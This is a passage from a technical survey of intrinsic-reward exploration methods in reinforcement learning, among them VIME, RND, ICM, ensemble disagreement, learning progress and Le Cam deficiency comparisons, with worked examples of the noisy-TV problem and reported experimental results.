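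This reply shows that designers have to choose a target, but some choices build in much stronger preferences about outcomes than others. The label-swapping test for intrinsic rewards helps to identify them. Suppose the agent should learn which coin lands heads most often. If heads and tails were swapped, that coin would become the one that lands heads least often and the agent would need to find a different one, so the target contains a preference for heads. If the target were all 1,000 biases, the agent would need the same knowledge after the swap as before. The wiring of the second lamp also passes the test, although choosing it as the target directs the agent to ignore the sealed box.

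The objection therefore works against targets chosen for low regret, but it is weaker against a general rule that rewards information about lasting properties and not about changing states. Under that rule, the coin no longer attracts the agent, and the designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. The rule doesn't help with the million boxes, where the designer has to either specify which ones matter or let the agent open them all.

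## Estimating what can be learned in agents with neural-network models

A computer can calculate the exact posterior for the drawer of coins because the hidden variable has only two values. When a neural network predicts what an agent's camera will show next, the natural hidden variable is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network may have millions of weights, and Bayes' rule requires an average over every possible setting of them. Even if each weight could take only ten values, a network with twenty weights would have 10²⁰ settings. Information gain is even harder to calculate, because the agent needs the posterior that would follow each observation it might make.

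Gaussian processes are models whose posteriors have an exact formula, so they avoid this problem. But Joseph and colleagues note that an earlier exploration method built on them works only when a few numbers describe the state. Agents that learn from images need a substitute. Most substitutes try to estimate the learning part of the three-part identity, and they differ mainly in how they try to keep noise out.

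### An approximate posterior over the weights

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the posterior but simplifies its shape. It treats the weights as independent and gives each one a bell curve with its own mean and width. After new observations, a technique called variational inference adjusts the curves to match the true posterior as closely as possible. The reward is the KL divergence from the old curves to the new ones.

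Suppose the model has one weight, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each observation equals the weight plus noise, also with a variance of 1. An observation of 2 moves the mean to 1 and halves the variance, which gives a reward of 0.86 bits. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, the reward is 0.5 bits, which equals the information gain about the weight.

With many weights, the match is no longer exact. Independent curves can't represent how the data constrain combinations of weights, so the method can misjudge how much there is to learn. It can also misjudge noise. If the noise in the example had a variance of 100 but the model assumed 1, each observation would move the mean much too far, and in the long run the reward would be about a hundred times too large. A TV could then hold the agent's attention for a long time before the reward faded. Hou and colleagues also point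 out that such methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale up to images or robots.

### Disagreement between networks

A cheaper approach replaces the posterior with a handful of networks, called an ensemble. *Model-Based Active Exploration*, or MAX (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019), has each network forecast what will happen next and measures

disagreement = H(average forecast) − average H(forecast)

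This is the forecasting formula for information gain, with the networks in place of the possible values of the hidden variable. If half the networks assign probability 1 to the sealed box containing 0 and half assign probability 1 to it containing 1, the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If every network assigns probability ⅛ to each picture on the TV, the disagreement is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. MAX also uses the networks to plan, so the agent can go where it predicts they will disagree.

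*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) instead uses the variance of the networks' single best predictions. Networks trained on squared error all learn to predict the TV's average picture, so they agree even though each remains wrong about every individual picture.

The networks take time to agree, however. If eight networks each predicted a different picture with certainty early in training, their disagreement at the TV would be 3 bits, even though there is nothing to learn there. Disagreement can also be too low. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction about a room the agent has never entered, and then the reward for going there is zero.

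Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that ensembles explored small grid worlds as well with a noisy TV as without one. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ensembles did worse when the researchers added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and worse still when the action showed uniformly random pixels instead. They suggest that disagreement stops being a good measure of epistemic uncertainty when a trap contains many new states. One likely reason is that each random picture is also an unfamiliar input for the next prediction, so the networks' predictions of what follows it can disagree.

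Ensembles can also count the same discovery twice. *Plan2Explore* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) rewards disagreement at every step of an imagined path, so a path that keeps returning to one uncertain corridor earns the full reward each time. Little and Sommer's planning agents had the same fault. Joseph and colleagues correct it with Conditional Information Gain (CIG), which is based on the rule that information gains along a path can be added together only if each step's gain excludes what earlier steps already revealed.

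Applying that rule directly to an ensemble runs into a limit. If the agent's only question is which of five networks is right, the answer contains at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and a single observation may supply all of it. Joseph and colleagues therefore compare the patterns of disagreement at different steps and reward step t with

r = log(Kₜ + N − overlap with earlier steps)

Kₜ is the disagreement at that step and N is an estimate of the noise. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 4 and N is 1. The first step contributes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the disagreement at the second step follows exactly the same pattern, the overlap is 3.2 and the second step contributes 0.85 bits. If the two patterns are unrelated, the second step also contributes 2.32 bits. The simplification that makes this calculation possible means that the total is no longer guaranteed to bound the true information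 gain.

Joseph and colleagues tested CIG on twelve tasks without task reward, running each method five times per task. Plan2Explore used the same networks as CIG, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward. In a series of seven rooms with closed doors, CIG reached the goal about ten times as often. On a randomly chosen task, it had a better than 79% chance of beating any one of the six other methods.

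In a maze with hidden keys and blocked doors, APT, a method that rewards the entropy of the states visited, succeeded about twice as often as CIG. APT and another method, E3B, also visited the most varied states across the tasks as a whole, but this variety gave a clear advantage only in that maze. APT's advantage disappeared when the agent could trigger noise.

### Distance from a fixed random network

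*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and converts each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to produce the same numbers, and the agent's reward is the second network's squared error.

The same observation always produces the same numbers, so the second network can learn them. The agent isn't predicting the future here, so a random result doesn't directly create an error. In the room with four devices, the second network would soon learn the numbers for the TV's eight pictures, and the reward for watching would disappear.

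RND doesn't estimate any of the three parts of the identity. It behaves more like a count bonus that also generalises across similar observations, and it tracks learning only where unfamiliar observations are also learnable. A screen of random pixels keeps producing observations the second network has never seen, but the agent can't learn to predict them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a TV the agent could switch on greatly reduced the agent's exploration in grid worlds, *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, although researchers had often assumed that RND was safe from noisy TVs.

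### Features that keep only what actions affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduces the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards prediction error measured on inverse-dynamics features instead of on the image itself. The network that learns these features only has to identify the agent's action, so training does not push it to encode leaves moving in the wind.

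Mohamed and Rezende's decoder, which estimates empowerment, also infers actions from their results. ICM infers actions only to learn its features, so it does not reward the agent for control. Its reward is still a form of surprise given the action, which reflects both learning and noise. The features remove only noise unrelated to the agent's actions.

This filter fails when the agent has a remote control, as it did in the 2018 maze. The features must include information about the screen to distinguish "change the channel" from "stand still", and the agent can't predict what will appear on the screen next.

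Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural example of a noisy TV in recordings of a curious agent playing the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding police, and the banks move to random places whenever the car moves from one maze to another. The agent repeatedly drove in and out of mazes, dropping dynamite that exploded at times it couldn't predict. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the agent explored the maze at first and then fell into this pattern. The example weakens the objection that noisy TVs exist only in worlds built to contain them.

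### Subtracting predicted noise

An agent could instead learn how noisy each situation is and take that amount off its reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network with two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and the variance it expects around that prediction. The reward is

r = squared error − η × predicted variance

With η = 1, this estimates the learning part in units of squared error instead of bits. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, a trained network predicts 0.9 with a variance of 0.09. The reward is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 for heads and 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 for tails, which averages to zero over many flips.

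But the reward is also zero if the network wrongly predicts that the coin is fair. It predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and the squared error is always 0.25, so subtracting the variance leaves zero. The network treats error that it could reduce by learning as noise, and the agent gets no reward for continuing to observe the coin. If the network predicts too little variance, the agent gets a reward for observing noise.

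Results therefore depend on how readily the network attributes its errors to noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues varied the setting that controls this. In grid worlds with a TV, raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new states the agent visited from 92 to 5. Without a TV, the number fell only from 100 to 85. They also warn that estimates of noise may become unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent needs them.

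In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, RND and inverse-dynamics features explored better than noise subtraction when there was no TV, but noise subtraction did best when there was a TV that the agent could switch on. Noise subtraction also kept agents out of the trap in *Bank Heist*. Some agents learned that the police would not chase them if they never robbed a bank, so they could drive around for very long periods.

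### Rewarding improvement

Learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, needs no estimate of how noisy the world is. The simplest version compares a network's error on an observation before and after training on it:

r = error before training − error after training

This version can reward the agent even when its model isn't improving. Suppose the model predicts a fair coin with one number, currently 0.5, and training moves that number a tenth of the way towards each result. If the coin lands heads, which counts as 1, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the agent gets a reward of 0.05. Every later toss also produces a reward, although the model never gets better at predicting the coin. To measure progress, the agent has to test the model on observations it hasn't just trained on, or average over many of them.

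Schmidhuber's later idea of compression progress does this by using the agent's whole history. An observation with a surprisal of 3 bits takes about 3 bits to store, so an agent with a better model can store the same history in fewer bits. The reward is the number of bits saved when the model improves. For example, an agent that believed the nine-in-ten coin was fair would need 1,000 bits to store 1,000 tosses. Once it had learned the bias, it would need about 469, plus a few bits to record the bias. The TV's pictures would take 3 bits each however long the agent watched, so watching it would earn no reward.

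Compression progress also accounts for limits on an agent's computing power. When a pseudo-random generator drives the TV, an agent can save many bits by discovering the generator, but if it lacks the computing power to do so, it saves none and loses interest. However, progress depends on how the agent learns as well as on what there is to learn. A subject may show no progress for a long time at first, so the agent may abandon it too soon. Re-encoding the whole history after each change also takes a lot of computation.

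Hou and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the logarithm of the squared error would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new one:

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The agent calculates the new error before training on that observation, which avoids the flaw in the one-step version. When the network already predicts a TV as well as possible, the old and new errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero.

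Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised form of this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that both reach zero together. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem is weaker than that, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two observations earns the larger reward. Because of the logarithm, reducing an error from 1 to 0.1 also earns the same reward as reducing it from 0.001 to 0.0001, so an agent could keep refining predictions that were already good enough.

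Hou and colleagues first repeated the experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. LPM's rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds before then, so an agent using it might temporarily have preferred the random pairs.

### A critic that estimates what will remain unpredictable

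Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from an aim close to compression progress, the total reduction in a model's error over everything the agent has seen. Checking the whole history at every step would take too long, but without discounting the sum simplifies. For each observation, all the later improvements add up to its error when the agent made it, minus its error at the end of training. This gives the reward

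r = current error − error that will remain after training

The agent can't know the remaining error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the errors left just after each update. Setting this estimate to zero reduces the reward to prediction error, and replacing it with the error after a single update gives one-step learning progress.

The critic's task is easier than the main network's, because the critic only has to learn how hard each observation is to predict. It also treats anything the main network is too small to learn as noise. This saves effort, but the agent will stop trying to learn things that a larger network could learn. If the main network forgets some of what it learned about one room while learning about another, its error in the first room rises and the agent can earn the reward there again.

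Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in one half showed a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. After the agent had moved for 35,000 steps, the researchers measured its model's error in predicting the fixed pictures. The table gives the average error over five runs, so lower is better.

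| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| RND, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| RND, using the picture | 6.84 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| The same reward with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 |

A model that predicted mid-grey for every pixel would score 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing about the learnable half. RND kept the agent away from the noise when it used positions, which repeat, but led the agent to it when it used the random pictures, which don't repeat.

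The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 53% for RND using positions and 43% for random movement. When given the true noise level instead of the estimate, the agent spent 95% of its time there.

One-step learning progress did worse than random movement, which fits the flaw in the coin example. The poor result of the count bonus for rarely visited cells is harder to explain. That bonus depends only on where the agent has been, so the random pixels can't have attracted the agent. The experiment was also small. Random movement is a strong baseline on an open grid, and Bhaskara and Wang did not compare their method with ensembles or ICM.

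### Noise in the background and noise on demand

The noise in Curiosity-Critic's grid occurs in particular places whatever the agent does, so an agent avoids it by going elsewhere. In CIG's tests and most of those by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, noise appears only when the agent takes a particular action, which it can do anywhere. Hou and colleagues tried both kinds in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 possible states. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In another, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

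Over ten runs of each, LPM visited an average of 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in each case. The other methods did worst with the photographs. Without noise, EDT had the best result, 1,276 states. It rewards states far from those the agent has already visited in the same episode.

They also tested the methods on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each method visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and showed a random observation. The table gives averages over five runs.

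| Method | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 35% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Inverse-dynamics features lost the most, as expected when the agent triggers the noise. LPM lost the least, but four other methods, including one not in the table, explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's six-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied widely between runs.

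LPM had the highest score in four of six comparisons, which covered three Atari games with and without triggered noise. Adding noise to *Space Invaders* lowered LPM's score by 4%, while the score of EME, which had been the highest without noise, fell to zero. Hou and colleagues also tested *Montezuma's Revenge* without added noise, and LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many.

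Some of these results conflict with earlier ones. Noise subtraction was almost unaffected by triggered noise in the grid worlds of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, but it lost 60% of its coverage with the car. It was also the worst method with the car when there was no noise, so its settings, which matter a lot, may not have suited the task. Ensembles were robust to noise in grid worlds in two studies but failed in *Super Mario Bros.* Joseph and colleagues argue that ensembles ignore noise by construction. In their maze for a four-legged robot, however, Plan2Explore explored less once the robot could change the colours of the walls at random, while CIG kept nearly all of its coverage.

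Each team that proposed one of these methods also designed the tests, chose the noise and ran the competing methods, and in nearly every noisy world the team's own method came out best. This makes the rankings less reliable than the reported failures, though not necessarily wrong. Several teams have independently found that triggered noise traps agents that use RND or inverse-dynamics features, but nobody has yet independently shown that LPM, CIG or Curiosity-Critic gives the best protection.

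### Exploring with a task in view

All these rewards can be added to the reward for a task. Many standard algorithms already add a small reward for varied actions, which makes the agent try things at random. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) also adds information gain, so that the agent favours actions it can learn from. The researchers prove that, in the simplified case of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, the agent's average shortfall compared with always playing the best machine goes to zero over time. They also report better results than existing algorithms on difficult control tasks, including some where the agent learns from images.

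Such an agent maximises the sum of its task reward, its action entropy H(A) and its estimated information gain. Its ability to avoid being distracted by a noisy TV, which shows unpredictable images with nothing to learn from them, therefore depends on how well it estimates information gain.

An agent can also explore without an explicit reward for novelty or information. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied a method that gives an agent one goal state and no other guidance. The agent learns to describe each state with a list of numbers, so that states that tend to follow one another have similar descriptions, and it heads for states whose descriptions resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all states have descriptions like the goal's. When the agent explores an area without finding the goal, training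 makes that area's descriptions less like the goal's, so the agent looks elsewhere. Once it reaches the goal, the descriptions of states along the successful path become more like the goal's, and the agent starts to repeat the route.

This reward doesn't estimate any part of the identity, and it isn't intrinsic, because someone has to choose the goal. Before the agent finds the goal, the reward acts more like a count bonus, since the agent gradually rules out places it has been. When Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the numerical descriptions with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about a hundred times as much experience. When they gave one patch of a maze the same description as the goal, the agent often made a detour there, even on its way to the real goal.

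### Which objective resembles human play?

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) calculates the objectives from recorded behaviour instead of training a separate agent on each one. Such training takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may be caused by the training rather than the objective. The recordings cover seven agents in three Atari games and *Minecraft*. For each agent, the paper estimates the entropy of its observations, its information gain and its empowerment. It compares these with the agent's task reward and with how much the situations the agent encountered overlapped with those human players encountered.

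All three objectives correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than with task reward. Entropy and information gain also correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than task reward did. An agent trained only to score points may find one routine that scores well and repeat it, while people explore, so a measure of variety can reflect aspects of human play that the score does not.

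The result gives little support to maximising entropy, though. These games contain few sources of endless randomness, so an agent that saw a wide variety of screens had usually reached new parts of the game. The comparison with humans also favours variety, because an agent that sees more situations is more likely to see the ones that people saw. None of the agents tried to maximise the entropy of its observations directly, and one that did could have achieved high entropy by watching a noisy TV while behaving nothing like a person.

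## Whether maximising these rewards collects the most evidence

Neither a high intrinsic reward nor a resemblance to human play shows how much an agent has found out. An agent could maximise its reward and still have less evidence than another course of action would have given it. Testing for this requires a way to compare evidence that doesn't rely on any of the rewards. Viteri and colleagues propose a comparison in which, roughly, one policy explores at least as well as another if someone could use the first policy's history to produce a faithful imitation of the second's, whichever world is real.

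### Comparing two signals

The idea comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who in the early 1950s defined when one experiment is more informative than another. An experiment here is anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown fact. *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives his definition in terms of decisions. The first experiment is more informative if, for any decision and any rule for basing it on the second signal, some rule for basing it on the first does at least as well, whatever the unknown fact is. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when one can imitate the second signal by processing the first, using random numbers if necessary.

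Suppose one sensor misreads a hidden bit one time in ten and another one time in four. Flipping 18.75% of the better sensor's readings at random makes it wrong one time in four, which reproduces the worse sensor perfectly, but no processing can make the worse sensor as reliable as the better one.

Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. In the earlier example, the agent takes a coin from a drawer that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If it tosses the coin and gets tails, the coin must be fair. Suppose a detector beeps half the time if the coin is two-headed and never if it is fair, so a beep proves that the coin is two-headed. If each coin is equally likely, the toss and the detector both have an information gain of 0.311 bits. But neither can imitate the other, because tails and a beep prove opposite things.

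Lucien Le Cam's theory measures how far an imitation falls short. The deficiency of an experiment E relative to a target experiment T is

δ(E, T) = min over decoders, max over worlds, of distance(decoded E, T)

A decoder is a rule for turning E's signal into an imitation of T's. It may use random numbers, but the rule must be the same in every world. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The best imitation of the detector from a toss reports a beep after a third of heads and never after tails. It beeps a third of the time for the two-headed coin instead of half, and a sixth of the time for the fair coin instead of never. Both errors are 1/6, so the deficiency is 1/6. Imitating a toss from the detector's signal gives the same deficiency.

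As Mariucci explains, deficiency also limits how much expected loss can increase from having the wrong signal. If the loss from a decision lies between 0 and 1, someone who has to use the toss instead of the detector can keep that increase to 1/6 or less, whichever coin it is.

### From signals to policies

When an agent follows a policy for t steps, its whole history is a signal about which world it is in. Viteri and colleagues therefore treat each policy as a series of experiments, one for each length of history. The first policy explores at least as well as the second if, for every n,

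δ(first policy's history after t steps, second policy's history after n steps) → 0 as t grows

Both policies start from the same point in the same world. The first may take much longer than the second, and the decoder can differ for each n. The first policy strictly dominates the second if it can imitate the second but the second cannot imitate it. A policy that can imitate every other policy explores completely.

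In the room with four devices there are four possible worlds, one for each combination of the bit in the box and the wiring of the second lamp. The TV's pictures have the same probabilities in all four, so a decoder can generate them with random numbers, and an agent gains no advantage by watching them. An agent that watches only the TV can't imitate a look into the box, because any decoder it uses will report the wrong bit at least half the time in some world. An agent that opens the box and tests the lamp once therefore strictly dominates the agent that watches only the TV. Watching the repeatedly tossed coin in the next room would add no evidence either, because the tosses have the same probabilities in every world.

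### The alarm and the display

In the alarm environment described earlier, the agent's first action is irreversible. It can inspect the machine and learn whether the alarm will ever ring, which leaves the display off, or it can play with the display and lose the chance to inspect. After the first step, updates from the display alternate with observations of the alarm. The alarm rings at most once, and the agent can hear it whichever action it chose.

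The agent assigns probability ½ to the alarm never ringing, ¼ to it ringing at the first opportunity, ⅛ to it ringing at the second, and so on.

An agent that inspects explores completely, because its history contains the inspection's answer and a record of the alarm, and a decoder can generate the display's digits and colours from their known probabilities. An agent that plays can't imitate the inspection. However long the agent has heard nothing, the alarm may still ring later or may never ring. The agent's history so far has the same probabilities in both cases, so a decoder must give the same mixture of answers in both and will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the deficiency is (1 − s)/2, whatever it does afterwards.

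The table gives the expected return in bits for each of the two first actions, with a discount factor of 0.9. The empowerment returns exclude the starting state, which is the same for both actions.

| Reward | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 2.68 | 8.01 |
| Empowerment, one action ahead | 0 | 4.74 |
| Information gain | 1.68 | 1.27 |

Most of the extra surprisal comes from the display's random colours, but some comes from the alarm. An agent that has inspected the machine expects 0.5 bits of surprisal on average from its first observation of the alarm, while one that hasn't expects 0.811 bits. An agent that skips the inspection knows less, so later observations surprise it more. The Square agent, which also seeks improbable observations, makes the same choice at every discount factor below 1.

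Empowerment favours the display because the agent's button determines the digit. The agent has 1 bit of influence over the next observation when it comes from the display, and none when the display is off. A longer horizon only changes which steps earn the bit. The total grows without limit, so Viteri and colleagues also compare averages and find that an agent that plays earns half a bit per step. This is a weaker criticism of empowerment than of surprise, because empowerment's defenders never claimed that maximising it collects the most evidence. The calculation also uses open-loop empowerment over the final observation alone, so it doesn't cover the closed-loop versions.

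The count bonus gives a reward of 1/√(n + 1) for an observation that has already occurred n times. There are four possible observations, labelled 0 to 3. After an inspection, almost every observation is a 0, because the display is off and the alarm is usually silent. With the display on, the observations spread over more labels, so each label's count grows more slowly. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects can earn at most 16.4, while one that plays and keeps pressing the same button earns about 24. When the number of steps is fixed at 64 or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection.

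Without a fixed end, this preference disappears. Under every policy, the bonuses sum to infinity and their average per step falls to zero, so each measure is the same for inspecting and playing. A full definition of an objective must therefore include how to add up its rewards.

The same paper finds similar failures in separate small worlds where one action reveals an unknown bit. Every optimal policy under the maximum occupancy principle takes that action only a third of the time, and an agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits never takes it. An agent rewarded for having distinct skills takes it at most half the time.

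Compression progress, the reward for storing the same history in fewer bits, is harder to judge because it depends on the compressor. Viteri and colleagues imagine two buttons, one that reveals a hidden bit and one that shows the result of a coin toss. Either way, the first result then repeats forever. Without information about which button is which, a compressor can't distinguish the two kinds of history. For any compressor the designer chooses, at least one arrangement of the buttons therefore has an optimal policy that never reveals the hidden bit. The argument assumes that the designer fixes the compressor before the buttons are arranged. A compressor built with information about which button reveals the bit might do better, but Viteri and colleagues leave that case open.

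### How the total can hide a missed inspection

An agent that maximises information gain chooses to inspect for any discount factor below 1 and any fixed number of steps. Inspecting gives 1 bit immediately, and later observations of the alarm give an expected 0.5 bits, 0.25 bits and so on, which add up to another 1 bit. An agent that plays instead gains nothing at first but then learns more from the alarm. Its first three observations of the alarm give an expected 0.811, 0.488 and 0.293 bits, and its total expected gain also approaches 2 bits.

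The prior has an entropy of exactly 2 bits, and listening forever removes all that uncertainty on average. Without discounting, every policy therefore has the same total information gain, even if it never inspects. The sum of squared changes in belief is also the same for every policy, at ⅔. Viteri and colleagues call this the Brier reward, after a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

As the discount factor approaches 1, the difference between inspecting and playing shrinks towards zero but always favours inspecting. At exactly 1, the agent has no preference between them, so a very patient agent and an undiscounted one have different preferences here.

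Discounting can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose one action reveals three hidden bits immediately and never reveals a fourth, while another reveals all four after ten steps. The second action gives strictly better evidence by the imitation test, which allows extra time. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed bits count for only 4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.39 bits, so the agent takes the three bits now, whereas without discounting it would wait for all four.

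### Four bits at once or three in instalments

How a reward measures each change in belief also matters. Another example has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four hidden bits. The agent's first action either reveals all four bits at once or starts a sequence that reveals three of them, one per step, and leaves the fourth permanently hidden.

Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards for the change from an old probability q to a new probability p, each summed over the worlds: information gain, the Brier reward, the Absolute reward |p − q|, and the Hellinger reward (√p − √q)². Orseau and colleagues proposed the Absolute and Hellinger rewards for knowledge-seeking agents.

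| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, no discounting | Three bits, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 | 2.71 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 | 2.71 |

Under the last two rewards, the agent takes the three bits and permanently gives up the fourth. With the Absolute reward, for example, learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest. This moves half the total probability from one group to the other, which earns a reward of 1. The next two bits earn 1 each, for a total of 3. If the agent learns all four bits at once, the probability of the true world rises by 15/16 and the others lose 15/16 between them, for a reward of 1.875. No single change can earn more than 2, so the agent earns more by learning the bits in separate steps.

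These two rewards did well in the alarm example. They lead an agent to inspect at every discount factor and also without discounting, where an agent rewarded for information gain is indifferent. Neither example alone gives a fair picture of them.

Economists have studied the same problem from the side of someone paying for information. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

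- it is never negative
- it is zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged
- the order in which news arrives makes no difference to the expected total

KL divergence and squared distance both pass. No metric on beliefs does, which rules out the Absolute reward. The Hellinger reward also fails, because revealing all four bits one at a time would earn 2.34, while revealing them together would earn 1.5. Frankel and Kamenica also show that paying an informant by a valid measure is the only way to ensure that they never benefit from delaying news. Similarly, an agent that maximises the Absolute reward has a reason to delay informing itself.

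### When information gain is sure to work

With finitely many possible worlds, undiscounted information gain passes the test completely. The theorem by Viteri and colleagues has these conditions:

- the numbers of worlds, actions and observations are all finite
- the prior gives every world a probability above zero
- the return is the undiscounted total
- the total equals the expected rise in a single score for the agent's belief, and this score is continuous and strictly convex

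A score is strictly convex if the average of two different beliefs always scores less than the average of their scores. Any evidence that could lead to different beliefs, depending on how it turns out, therefore raises the expected score. Both negative entropy, which gives information gain, and the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives the Brier reward, are strictly convex.

Under these conditions, a policy that strictly dominates another always has a higher return. If complete exploration is possible, the optimal policies are exactly those that achieve it. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will identify the true world, since the available actions may never reveal it.

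The fourth condition is stronger than Frankel and Kamenica's validity. If someone's decision depends only on the first of the four bits, a valid measure would give learning three bits the same value as learning all four. It would never reward delay, but it would give an agent no reason to learn the rest.

Finiteness matters because the return is an average over worlds, while the criterion requires small errors in every world. If the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε means the error in any world is at most ε/a. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1.6% in each. The alarm example has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so no such limit exists.

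The guarantee extends to infinite collections of worlds that are compact and in which every world has a positive probability. Compactness here means that any sequence of worlds has a subsequence that converges to a world in the collection. For information gain, the prior's entropy must also be finite. The alarm worlds are not compact because, as the ring moves later, the machine approaches one that announces a ring on inspection and then stays silent forever, and the agent's list doesn't include that machine.

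If the designer added the faulty machine to the list with positive probability, information gain would favour inspection even without discounting. The agent could never learn from silence whether its machine was faulty or simply had no ring to produce, but it could find out by inspecting the machine. The tie therefore depends on the agent being completely certain that the machine isn't faulty.

### A score for every improvement

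For collections of worlds that the theorem doesn't cover, Viteri and colleagues build a score directly from the imitation errors. They list enough target experiments to come arbitrarily close to any experiment the agent could carry out in a finite number of steps. The list can be infinite but countable, because probabilities that are fractions are enough to approximate all the others. The score is

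J = 1 − (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …)

Each error is the deficiency that remains for that target no matter how much history the agent collects. The weights are positive and sum to 1. If one policy strictly dominates another, none of its errors is larger and at least one is smaller, so its score is higher. In every example above where complete exploration is possible, the policies that maximise this score achieve it.

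Sometimes complete exploration isn't possible. Suppose there are two hidden bits, and the agent's first action reveals one of them and destroys the other. An agent that reads the first bit with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 for that bit and s/2 for the other. Changing s reduces one error but increases the other, so no policy dominates any other. Maximising the score can still select a policy, but which one depends on the weights, and the theory provides no way to decide which bit should get more weight.

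More seriously, no general procedure can calculate the score. The proof uses two worlds that differ in one hidden bit, which the agent can reveal at any time or leave hidden by waiting. An agent could run a computer program in the background, one step per turn, and reveal the bit only if the program finishes. If the program finishes, the agent eventually gets the same evidence as one that reveals the bit immediately, and has the same score. If the program never finishes, the agent has the same lower score as one that always waits. A procedure that calculated the score accurately enough could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved no general procedure can do.

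The same argument applies to any score that never ranks worse evidence higher and gives revealing the bit a higher value than always waiting. This includes the undiscounted total of information gain, even though this example has only two worlds. Discounted information gain avoids the problem because revealing the bit in the distant future adds almost nothing to the score, so an approximate answer needs only finitely many steps. But it gives different scores to the same evidence collected at different times. Either kind of score may be easy to calculate in a restricted setting where a designer knows when the evidence will arrive.

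### A small planning study

Viteri and colleagues also tested whether directly minimising imitation error helps an agent that has only a few steps. They used 22 collections of four or eight worlds and calculated optimal three-step policies for several objectives, with no learning involved. One objective minimised the average error in imitating all 128 deterministic three-step policies. They then measured each optimal policy's worst error in imitating any of the 32,768 deterministic four-step policies, which none of the objectives had used.

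Minimising the average error gave a lower worst error than maximising the Brier reward in 18 of the 22 collections, an equal one in two and a higher one in two. A third approach minimised the largest three-step error while keeping the Brier reward at least as high as the average-error policy's. Its worst error was lower than that policy's in 15 collections and higher in six. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy could imitate the other exactly, so the results mostly reflect different compromises, with no clear winner.

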